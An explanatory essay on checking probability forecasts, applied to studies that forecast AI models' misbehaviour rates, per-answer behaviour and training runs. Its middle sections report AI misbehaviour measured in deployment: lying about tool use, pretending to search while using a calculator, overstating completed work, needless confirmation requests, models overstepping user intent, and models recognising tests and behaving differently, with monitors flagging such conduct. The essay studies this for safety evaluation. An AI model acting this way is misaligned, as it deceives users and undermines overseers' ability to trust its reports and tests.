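For a forecaster like B, the frequencies already rise with the stated probabilities in nearly every record, so merging changes nothing there. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that in such cases their split is the same as Murphy's, so B's average calibration error of 0.0165 remains. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026), a study of language models that uses the merging procedure, warns that the fit can be optimistic and keeps the Brier score on fresh data as its main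 measure. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) calculates the miscalibration of a set of premiums in two ways that would agree with unlimited data. The reference value is 1.2274, and the two methods give 0.9934 and 1.2591. The guide attributes the second result's overestimate to fitting and scoring the procedure on the same data.

In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, merging estimated the true frequencies more accurately than fixed or adaptive bins in almost every setting, including small samples. It was slightly worse than a very small number of bins only when the true frequency hardly changed with the stated probability, which means the forecaster had almost no resolution. An analyst who suspects that a forecaster knows very little may therefore do better with two or three bins chosen in advance.

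### How long it takes to check the numbers

Suppose a developer gives each of ten behaviours a 10% chance of appearing, and none appears. This would happen 35% of the time if 10% was right (0.9¹⁰), and 90% of the time if the true chance was 1%. The record favours 1%, but by a factor of less than three, and few people would reject a forecaster on that evidence.

To calculate how many forecasts a proper check needs, suppose someone tests whether the true rate is lower than the stated one. She accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a forecaster who is right and wants an 80% chance of catching one who is wrong. If the forecaster says p and the true rate is r, the usual normal approximation gives

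n = (1.645√(p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(r(1 − r)))² / (p − r)²

| Stated probability | True rate | Forecasts needed at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 69 |
| 90% | 85% | about 250 |
| 60% | 50% | about 150 |

Detecting a calibration gap half as large takes roughly four times as many forecasts, all at the same probability. A forecaster who uses ten different probabilities would need that many at each one, unless the checker assumes that the errors at different probabilities are related. Fitting a straight line makes that assumption, so it can work with less data.

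Passing a calibration test on few outcomes is weak evidence of good calibration. If 18 of 20 forecasts of 90% come true, the match is perfect, but a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 70% to 97%. The usual test assumes that the forecasts are calibrated and rejects that assumption only on strong evidence, so a short record makes it easy to pass. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) instead describes a band that contains the whole curve of true frequencies with a guaranteed probability, even in small samples, as long as the true frequency never falls when the stated probability rises. If the band stays close enough to the diagonal, where the true frequency equals the stated probability, the forecaster has shown that the calibration is good enough. With 20 outcomes, the band would be far too wide to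 show this.

With a very long record, a test will detect miscalibration too small to matter. Dimitriadis and Puke compared two models' forecasts of how much a stock index would vary from day to day between 2008 and 2022. The standard test rejected the calibration of the model with the better score but did not reject the other's. The better model's calibration error was only 0.034, while its advantage in resolution was about 0.78.

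All these sample sizes, and the uncertainty bands that Dimitriadis and colleagues draw on their diagrams, also assume that the outcomes are independent. The outcomes for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in one new model may not be, because a single change in training could make several of them more common at once. The record would then give less information than 20 independent outcomes, possibly far less.

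### Sorting usually shows first

With the same 5% risk and 80% chance, it takes about 21 questions to show that the event is more common in one of B's groups than in the other. Checking that events B forecasts at 0.6 don't really happen half the time takes about 150 such forecasts, and B would have to answer about 375 questions to make that many. A record of 20 questions can therefore give decent evidence that B tells cases apart, but it takes a much longer record to confirm B's numbers to within ten percentage points.

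It takes even more questions to show that B beats a constant forecast of 0.3 on the Brier score. B's average advantage is 0.06 per question, but it varies so much between questions that the test needs about 74 of them. B needs accurate probabilities as well as good sorting to win on the score, while the test for sorting ignores the values of the probabilities. Dimitriadis and Puke found the same pattern in forecasts of US inflation. Professional forecasters usually had better scores than consumers, but the difference was typically not statistically significant. The two groups were about equally well calibrated, and a test of resolution alone found a significant difference in favour of the professionals.

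The advantage depends on how much the outcome rates differ between the forecaster's groups. If B's two groups were of equal size and had rates of 0.35 and 0.25, it would take about 520 questions to show that they differ, and a calibration check might well need fewer. The test also assumes that B chose the two groups before seeing any outcomes. If an analyst tries several groupings of the forecasts and reports the best one, the result reflects her search as much as B's forecasting.

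Bad calibration can show up as quickly as good sorting. C gives 40% of the questions a probability of 1, so a single "no" among them proves C wrong. D gives 0.1 to eight questions where the true rate is 0.6. At the true rate, four or more of the eight would come out "yes" about 83% of the time, but if D's number were right, that would happen only 0.5% of the time. So 20 outcomes are enough to show that labels as far off as C's or D's are wrong, but not to show that B's labels are right.

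## Forecasts of misbehaviour rates across model releases

A forecast of a rate is easier to check than a yes/no forecast. If a model misbehaves in 35 of every 100,000 replies, a sample of 700,000 replies contains about 250 cases, and chance will usually shift the measured rate by only about 6%. But a developer has only so many kinds of misbehaviour to forecast, so the record of forecasts can still be short. The fullest published record, from OpenAI, covers 20 kinds. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave and then counted how often it did.

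### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers usually test a model on prompts chosen because they are difficult, so the failure rate on these prompts is a poor guide to how often the model will fail in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues instead start from real conversations with the model already in use. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model reply. If 25 in every 100,000 of these replies contain hateful content, they forecast the same rate for the new model in use. After the release, they measure the rate in real conversations with the new model in the same way.

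The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. It excluded business customers, OpenAI staff, programming tools, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

Eleven of the 20 categories concern content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of misleading behaviour, such as inventing search results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. A separate model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded every reply, both in the simulation and after release, so the forecasts predict how many cases the grader will find. If the grader misses some kind of lie in both sets of conversations, the forecast can look accurate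 even though the true rate is higher.

The method also addresses the problem that models often recognise tests and may behave differently in them, which could make any forecast based on tests inaccurate. The team asked GPT-5.2 whether each conversation came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled as tests 98.9–100% of conversations from standard tests, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

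The simulation replaces only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would react to the new model over several messages. Williams and colleagues say that simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments.

### What the team registered

On 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, the team publicly registered its forecasts and three hypotheses. The main hypothesis was that the simulated rates would be more accurate than a reference forecast of no change from the previous model, GPT-5.2. The second was that they would be more accurate than forecasts based on Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The third was that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of replies, and a search of the real conversations found none.

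Challenging Prompts gives a failure rate on hard cases, which the team had to convert into a rate for ordinary use. For each of the nine categories the test covers, they fitted a line relating the two rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used it to convert GPT-5.4's test result. A line fitted to only three points is unreliable. GPT-5.4 failed none of the test's prompts on non-violent crime, for example, so the line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4. Challenging Prompts is therefore a weak baseline for forecasting rates, though OpenAI does use it in release decisions.

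The team compared the methods using a version of the logarithmic score that works on counts. For each category, they took the difference between the two methods' scores. If neither method were better, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. They therefore computed the average difference for every possible combination of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations in which the average favoured the simulation at least as much as the observed average did.

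### Did the simulation get the direction right?

Williams and colleagues also judge their forecasts by whether they predicted the direction of each change and by how close the predicted rates were to the observed ones. The first test measures discrimination, the ability to tell which behaviours will become more common and which will become rarer, and the second measures calibration. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the observed rate of harassment rose from 32 to 70 per 100,000, while the simulated rate rose from 28 to 39. The forecast got the direction right, but its rate for GPT-5.1 was little more than half the observed rate.

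The direction results cover 27 comparisons with Challenging Prompts, across three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and nine categories. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, since the team simulated the two earlier releases in retrospect. The last two rows of the table aren't in the paper but follow from its list of the 27 comparisons.

| Comparisons | Number | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
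|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |
| Rate changed at least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Rate changed less than that | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| Challenging Prompts gave a direction | 24 | 17 (71%) | 16 (67%) |

The headline result is that the simulation got the trend right for 92% of the 13 larger changes, against 54% for the method it was compared with. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and the other method in 16. *The Decoder*, a news site, reported the 92% figure in *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* without mentioning that it covers only the larger changes.

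Part of that lead comes from the extremism category. None of the four models failed any of the extremism prompts in the test, so Challenging Prompts predicted no direction of change, and the team counted all three cases as wrong. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn which method warns a developer more often. But where both methods predicted a direction, the simulation got only one more case right. Always guessing "up" would have been right in 8 of the 13 larger changes, one more than Challenging Prompts.

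Larger changes are worth examining separately because when a rate hardly moves, its measured direction is partly luck and a developer has less reason to care about it. Before a release, however, a developer can't know which rates will move, only which changes the simulation predicts to be large. In the published figures, the simulated rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 comparisons. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of those 12, compared with 10 of the other 15. Large predicted changes therefore seem worth taking seriously, but the evidence comes from only three releases, and one change in training may have moved several categories together.

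The same approach works less well for outsiders, who can't see ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues tried it on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, using 100,000 conversations for each of the three newer models. Forecasts based on WildChat picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time (p = 0.0025). The forecast rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. WildChat lets an auditor make her own forecast and compare it with the developer's, much like the control group that Chan proposed.

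### How close the rates were

Across the 20 categories and three releases, the simulated and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91. The team calculated it on the logarithms of the rates, which is sensible because the rates range from less than 1 to over 300 per 100,000. Such a high correlation seems like strong evidence that the simulation works. The table gives the rates for GPT-5.4, with the categories that changed most at the top.

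| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, observed | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | Simulation |
| Remarks on being in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | Simulation |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Previous rate |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Simulation |
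| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | Previous rate |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| False claims of background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | Simulation |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | Simulation |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Simulation |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | Previous rate |
| Claims of real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | Previous rate |
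| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | Previous rate |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | Simulation |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Previous rate |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | Simulation |
| Help with non-violent crime | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | Simulation |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | Previous rate |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | Previous rate |
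| Overstating completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | Previous rate |

The paper doesn't give the same correlation for the forecast that nothing will change, but readers can calculate it from these rounded rates. Over the 20 categories, the correlation of the logarithms is about 0.88 for the simulated rates and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates, so copying the old model's rates would have done about as well on this measure as the simulation. Both figures are new calculations, not results from the paper, so they are worth checking.

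The correlation is high because misbehaviour rates differ far more between categories than between models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each concealed uncertainty about 245 times in every 100,000 replies and produced extremist content fewer than five times. A forecaster can therefore achieve a high correlation just by knowing which kinds of misbehaviour are common, much as knowing the two islands' climates was enough for positive skill in Hamill and Juras's example.

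Predicting how the rates would change is a harder test. The correlation between the simulated and observed changes from GPT-5.2's rates, again calculated from the table using logarithms, is about 0.39. Without calculator hacking, the simulation's largest miss, it is about 0.73. The true correlation may be somewhat lower, since both changes start from the same measured GPT-5.2 rate, and any noise in that rate makes them look more alike. The simulation does seem to have predicted the changes to some extent, but how well depends heavily on whether calculator hacking is included.

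### Why "no change" was hard to beat

The simulated rate was closer than the previous rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but the simulation was slightly worse on average on the registered score. The test did not support the main hypothesis (p = 0.66).

Williams and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, and the simulation has some fixed errors. Suppose the simulation is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour's rate changes by a factor of 1.1, the old rate will be the better forecast, because it comes from real conversations and has no simulation error. If the rate triples, the simulation will be much closer. Consistent with this, the simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

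OpenAI argues that the categories with large changes matter most, and a developer who assumes that nothing will change gets no warning of them. But the forecast's success in 8 of those 11 categories is weaker evidence than it looks. A category belongs to that group exactly when the previous rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5 or more, so these are the categories where the previous rate did worst, and almost any reasonable forecaster would beat it there. The forecast won only 3 of the other 9, where the previous rate did best. The fair comparison is over all 20 categories, where the two are about level. Going by the rates in the table, the median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

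The team's chosen score also gives a few categories most of the influence. It penalises missing by a given factor roughly in proportion to how common the behaviour is. For extremism, GPT-5.2's rate was too low by a factor of five and the simulation's by a factor of three and a half. The simulation gained about 70 times more from lying about tools, where its advantage was also large but the behaviour was much more common. Fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking account for about four-fifths of all the differences between the two methods, counting those in both directions. Without the fabricated facts category, the simulation would have come out ahead on average.

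Williams and colleagues say that they care more about forecasts that miss by a large factor than about absolute differences, but that they used the logarithmic score for the tests because errors measured as factors are awkward to test statistically. So their main test doesn't quite measure what they care about. This probably made little difference to the result, because the two methods also perform about equally well when errors are measured as factors.

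### Three sets of p-values

The team first registered forecasts on 6 March. After GPT-5.4's release, it made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April it registered new forecasts, which are the ones in the table. The categories, hypotheses, score and tests stayed the same. According to Williams and colleagues, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, though the two weeks of conversations that supplied them had ended in March. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two mistakes in the forecasts it was using for comparison.

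In an appendix, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives the results for all three stages.

| Stage | Closer than previous rate | p | Closer than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

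The change in the average from 0.20 to 0.66 comes from one mistyped number. The registered file gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000, but the real figure was 267.7. GPT-5.4's rate turned out to be 322.3, so the error made the previous-rate forecast look far worse than it was. Recalculating that category's score with the correct figure reproduces the whole change.

The other mistake was in the code that converted the Challenging Prompts results into rates. Correcting it strengthened the Challenging Prompts forecast and raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. There are 512 possible combinations of signs across the nine categories, and 24 of them now favour the simulation at least as much as the real result does, up from 3. Williams and colleagues made the correction after seeing the outcomes, so they say readers shouldn't treat the final result as confirming their hypothesis.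 They deserve credit for saying so, and for publishing two corrections that made their own method look worse.

For most purposes, the April forecasts are nearly as good as forecasts made before the release. A forecaster can't fit her numbers to outcomes she hasn't seen, and public registration prevents her from changing them later. But this depends on the team's word that nobody looked at the outcomes first. GPT-5.4 had also been in use for more than six weeks when the April forecasts were made, so people at OpenAI may have picked up some idea of how it behaved. A developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 could have used only the March forecasts, and neither comparison based on those was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

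A test on 20 categories, most with small differences, would also have trouble detecting a modest advantage, so the simulation could be somewhat better or somewhat worse than the previous rate. Testing more releases with the same method would help.

### The largest miss

Calculator hacking is OpenAI's name for a model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4. It rose to 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

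To find the cause, they simulated GPT-5.4 again, this time using real user conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and conversations then match real use, so any remaining gap must come from differences between the simulated and real environments, or from chance. Comparing the two simulations shows how much error came from using GPT-5.2's conversations in place of GPT-5.4's.

For calculator hacking and most of the other large misses, the main cause was a simulated environment that didn't match real use. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the mismatch arose because it generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users, a problem it says it has since fixed. This would probably affect a behaviour involving a web browser more than one like graphic violence. The errors can also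 partly cancel, so a forecast may be close for the wrong reasons.

This is encouraging in one way, because the team can improve software more easily than it can foresee what users will ask. But before the release, nobody could have known that the forecast for calculator hacking was the one to distrust. The forecast of 15.9 for help with violent crime came from the same simulation and was exactly right. The paper's error bars reflect only how many conversations the team sampled, so they don't show that a forecast could be off by a factor of 21. A forecaster who noticed the drop from 11.0 to 1.7 might have doubted the forecast, and might try to learn a correction from earlier releases.

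Calculator hacking is also the only new behaviour that the method would have caught. It appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team's automated search later found it in a simulation of that model. Simulation revealed the behaviour in one model, but its estimate of how common it would be in another was badly wrong.

Part of the error is unrelated to the simulation, because a model's rate of misbehaviour changes over time. Williams and colleagues compared each model's rates from week to week. For the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. The reverse was true only for the categories that changed most. OpenAI adjusts a model's instructions while it is in use, which may explain some of the variation. An observed rate therefore depends on which fortnight the team measured, and no forecast made before the release could match it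 perfectly. The weekly variation also suggests that a forecaster should use the most recent conversations available, but the team used conversations from a longer period.

### Later releases

OpenAI published experimental estimates of this kind in the system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report that accompanies the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) says that the company can't fairly check those estimates because it has since changed the simulation too much. OpenAI promises to prioritise such checks in future cards.

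The July card has new forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models released together, but only for disallowed content. OpenAI estimated, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its rules on harassment. It expected about as much disallowed content overall as from GPT-5.5, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad responses on mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. Only these two changes were statistically significant at the 10% level. OpenAI didn't adjust for testing many categories, so about one in ten categories would pass the test by chance even if nothing had changed.

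The direction of a change is now predicted by comparing simulations of the two models, so that errors common to both cancel out. The study also made this comparison, which gave the wrong direction for sexual content. The simulated rate for GPT-5.4 was 92.1, above GPT-5.2's observed rate of 88.7 but below GPT-5.2's simulated rate of 100.3. Comparing the two simulations therefore predicted a decrease, while comparing with the observed rate would have correctly predicted an increase. The observed rate rose to 110.2. Comparing two simulations should still usually be safer, because a simulation that always gives two-thirds of the true rate will get every direction right. Its rates will be wrong, though, so a developer who wants to know whether a behaviour will exceed some limit needs more than this comparison.

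OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and found a median error of a factor of 1.2. This checks only the simulated surroundings. It doesn't test whether conversations with the old model are a good guide to those with the new one, and it isn't a forecast, since the outcomes were already known.

Programming work is harder to simulate, because a model may make hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms being forecast. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 records of work by OpenAI's staff. At first, a model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close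 to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI's simulations also showed GPT-5.6 Sol overstepping what users intended far more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) makes a similar comparison for the next model. On 54,218 programming tasks from OpenAI's staff, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies for serious misbehaviour and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the two models were equally prone to it and the flags were independent, a split that uneven would happen about once in 4,000 times. But Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records. The judge picked the simulated record only 42.6% of the time. OpenAI reports that, leaving out the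 tasks where either model voiced such a suspicion, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags.

This forecast concerns discrimination, since it predicts which model will misbehave less and by roughly how much. It is difficult to check because staff will give Astra different tasks from the ones they gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a problem OpenAI chose the simulation partly to avoid. The Astra card's benchmarks for disallowed content use only the Challenging Prompts and other deliberately difficult cases, and OpenAI says the failure rates on these don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI doesn't compare the July forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol with the rates that followed, either alongside these benchmarks or in the section on alignment.

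## Forecasts of single answers, training runs and benchmark results

Forecasts of how a model will handle a particular request can be checked much sooner than forecasts of misbehaviour rates. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that users need forecasts at this level of detail, and illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars. All six average 62.5% performance, but one does badly mainly on winding roads, another mainly in fog, and two others fail in no simple pattern. A passenger about to cross a foggy mountain pass learns little from the average.

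The example also shows that resolution depends on the system as well as the forecaster. If nobody can predict which trips a car will fail on, the best available forecast for every trip is 62.5%. The paper concludes that, all else being equal, people should prefer the system whose failures they can predict.

### Will the model give the same answer again?

Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, studied reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. From a single run, the researchers forecast how likely the model is to give the same answer on a second run, and how much that chance would fall if someone deleted a particular part of the question.

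The outcomes come from running the model ten times on each question and ten more times with each part removed. The outcome for the first forecast is the share of the other runs that gave the same answer. The forecaster is a copy of the model with a small added network that outputs a number between 0 and 1, and both were trained together on these outcomes. It reads the question, the working and the answer once, and never runs the original model.

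They compared it with two much larger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same working and estimated the same quantities. They also tried simple signals from inside the original model, such as the probability it had given its own final answer. The table shows the results for one of their two target models, Qwen3.5-2B, as rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 when the forecasts put the cases in the right order and 0 when the forecast order is unrelated to the true order.

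| Forecaster | Effect of deleting part of the question | Chance of repeating the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Signal inside the model | 0.02 | 0.21 |

This is good evidence of discrimination, and the trained forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated computing power. Even a perfect forecaster would score below 1, because outcomes based on so few runs are noisy.

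Rank correlation doesn't measure calibration, though. Suppose the forecaster gives three answers a 90%, 80% and 70% chance of recurring, and they actually recur 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The rank correlation is 1. But an operator who sends an answer to a human reviewer whenever its forecast chance of recurring is below 50% would send none of them, when she should have sent the second and third. The Pearson correlation, which Levy and colleagues also report, ignores shifts and changes of scale too. Their forecasts are already numbers between 0 and 1, so they could easily add a calibration error and a comparison with a constant forecast. An operator who only wants to review the least stable 5% of answers doesn't need either, and one who can rerun some answers can recalibrate the forecasts herself.

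Levy and colleagues conclude that the written working carries information that a plain reading misses. Their test on their main target model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, supports this for one forecast but hardly for the other. Removing the working lowered the correlation for repeated answers from 0.57 to 0.32, but for deleted text only from 0.72 to 0.71, so for that forecast the question and answer alone worked almost as well. The forecast for deleted text also covers only questions on which the model gave the same answer in at least 70% of its runs, and an operator couldn't tell from a single run whether a question qualifies.

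The forecaster also needs to be trained on outcomes from the kind of question it will be used on. When Levy and colleagues trained it on two sets of questions and tested it on a third, the correlations for repeated answers were 0.24 on claims checked against Wikipedia, 0.12 on maths word problems and 0.005 on logic puzzles. Brief further training on the third set raised them to 0.54, 0.19 and 0.44.

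The last test was to forecast whether the model would have answered differently if the user's message had not contained a hint about the answer. A forecaster first trained on deleted text scored 0.80, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77. The 610 test cases came from only 122 original questions, so the 0.03 lead could be due to chance.

### Forecasting an answer before it begins

He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, make their forecast earlier, after the model has read the request but before it starts to answer. They forecast the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text), averaged over the coming answer. They trained forecasters on 500,000 requests to Qwen3.5-9B, with four answers to each. Two kinds of forecaster predict only the mean of these averages across possible answers. Two others, the Gaussian and the flow, predict their full distribution.

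He and Jiralerspong score the average with R², a skill score whose reference is always forecasting the mean over all requests, the equivalent of forecaster A. R² kept improving as they added training requests. For the spread, they report a proper score, along with a rank correlation and a variance ratio, which roughly correspond to discrimination and calibration. The rank correlation measures how well the forecaster identifies which requests produce varied answers. The variance ratio compares the forecast spread with the real one, and they treat 1 as ideal.

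| Requests | Rank correlation, Gaussian | Rank correlation, flow | Variance ratio, Gaussian | Variance ratio, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats, as in training | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.53 | 1.30 |
| Requests that provoke odd behaviour | 0.61 | 0.63 | 1.96 | 1.86 |
| Tests of following instructions | 0.68 | 0.61 | 1.55 | 1.83 |

The forecasters can tell fairly well which requests produce varied answers, but they overstate how varied the answers are. Some of the extra spread may be justified, because a forecaster who is unsure of the average has to allow for her own error as well as the real variation. If her average is typically off by 0.7 of the true standard deviation, a calibrated forecast of the next answer should have about 1.5 times the true variance. A ratio of predicted to true spread above 1 therefore means too much spread only if the forecast is meant to describe the model's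 own randomness. Counting how often real answers fall inside the predicted ranges would test whether the forecasts are calibrated.

He and Jiralerspong also tested whether forecast activations could predict behaviour. They trained simple classifiers to recognise behaviours such as deception in the activations of real answers, using labels from another language model, and applied them to the forecast activations. The forecast of the average activations beat a classifier that used only the activations from reading the request in all four groups of behaviours, though some gains were small. Both methods give the same score to all four answers to a request, so neither can identify which of them will be deceptive. The measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, depends only on how the cases are ranked. Random ranking scores about the base rate, which the paper reports for each group. The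 measure doesn't test whether a score of 0.2 means a 20% chance of deception.

### Training runs

Developers also forecast how training will go, because stopping a bad run early saves money. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs of language models. They showed each forecaster the first 20% of a run, along with its settings, a description and some of its code, and asked it to predict the values at eight later points. The value is usually the loss, which measures the model's errors and tends to fall. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, it is usually the reward.

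The reference forecast repeats the last observed value to the end of the run. Zhao and colleagues divide the forecaster's average error on each run by the reference's, take the geometric mean of these ratios across runs, and subtract it from 1 to get a skill score. Because the mean is geometric, dividing one forecaster's mean ratio by another's gives the first forecaster's mean ratio with the second as the reference. The last column uses this method to change the reference to the best program that fits a curve to the first 20% of the run and uses no other information about it. The column is approximate because the forecasters didn't all give valid answers on the same runs.

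| Runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Best curve fitter | Better language model against the curve fitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss curves | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Runs shared by the public | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

The highest score in the table, 0.66, is the least impressive because it is for loss curves, which predictably keep falling for a while. That makes the last value an easy reference to beat, and most of the 0.66 disappears when the reference is a curve fitter instead. Reward curves are so noisy that the last value is hard to beat, and the language models add much more there.

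Some of the errors are consistently in one direction. Claude Opus 5 forecast one group of 47 fine-tuning runs well from the curve alone, with a skill of 0.57. With the settings, description and code, its skill on the same runs fell to 0.01. It typically forecast 2.7 times the real fall in loss, and its forecast of the final loss was too low on 43 of the 47 runs. Most of its explanations mentioned memorisation or overfitting, so it had probably given too much weight to the number of times the run would repeat its training data. Someone with a few finished runs of this kind could remove much of the error by shrinking all the forecast falls by the same factor.

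A bias like this may not matter to a developer who only wants to know which run to continue. In a simulation, Zhao and colleagues found that an error shared by a whole set of runs lowers the skill score without changing how the runs are ranked. They also replayed ten sets of pretraining runs, continuing only the run in each set that GPT-5.6 Sol forecast to end best. On average, the gap between that run's final loss and the best final loss was within 1% of the set's range. This took 34% to 43% less training than continuing enough of the current leaders to do equally well. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using the forecasts was no better than continuing the current leaders.

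GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of a code change that would take effect only after the first 20% of a run, and picked the better run in all 36 pairs. This is the paper's most striking result, but it needs more caution because Zhao and colleagues made the 36 pairs by repeating the same change with different settings and random seeds. A forecaster who correctly judged once that the change would hurt would get all 36 right. GPT-5.6 Sol also came close on the size of the effect, forecasting a rise in loss of 0.098 against a measured rise of 0.116.

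The forecasters also gave ranges that should contain the true value 80% of the time, but the main comparison scores only the midpoints, so it doesn't test the ranges. On a separate panel of 350 runs, the leading curve fitter's ranges contained 53% of the true values, while those from a small language model that Zhao and colleagues trained for the task contained 80%.

No forecaster could reliably predict which runs would fail. Shortly before a run failed, with 2% of its budget to go, the two strongest language models rated it more likely to fail than a healthy run 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 10% to go, the figures were 61% and 67%. When Zhao and colleagues used the forecasts as an alarm and allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 36% of the failures and a simple statistical model caught 41%.

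### Progress made by research agents

Zhao and colleagues also tested the same models on curves from research agents, which are AI systems that make repeated attempts at a task. Each curve shows the best score so far, so it rises in steps with long flat stretches between them. Over 47 tasks from eight collections, no method that forecast one run at a time clearly beat predicting that the score would stay at its last value. Average skill was −0.11 for GPT-5.6 Sol, −0.05 for Claude Opus 5 and −0.08 for the curve fitter, and each uncertainty range includes zero. Skill differed widely between collections. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.44 on one and −0.89 on another.

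These scores leave out runs that never improved after the cut-off, because repeating the last value has zero error on them and the ratio would divide by zero. On those runs, GPT-5.6 Sol forecast a gain 81% of the time, Claude Opus 5 85% and the curve fitter 25%.

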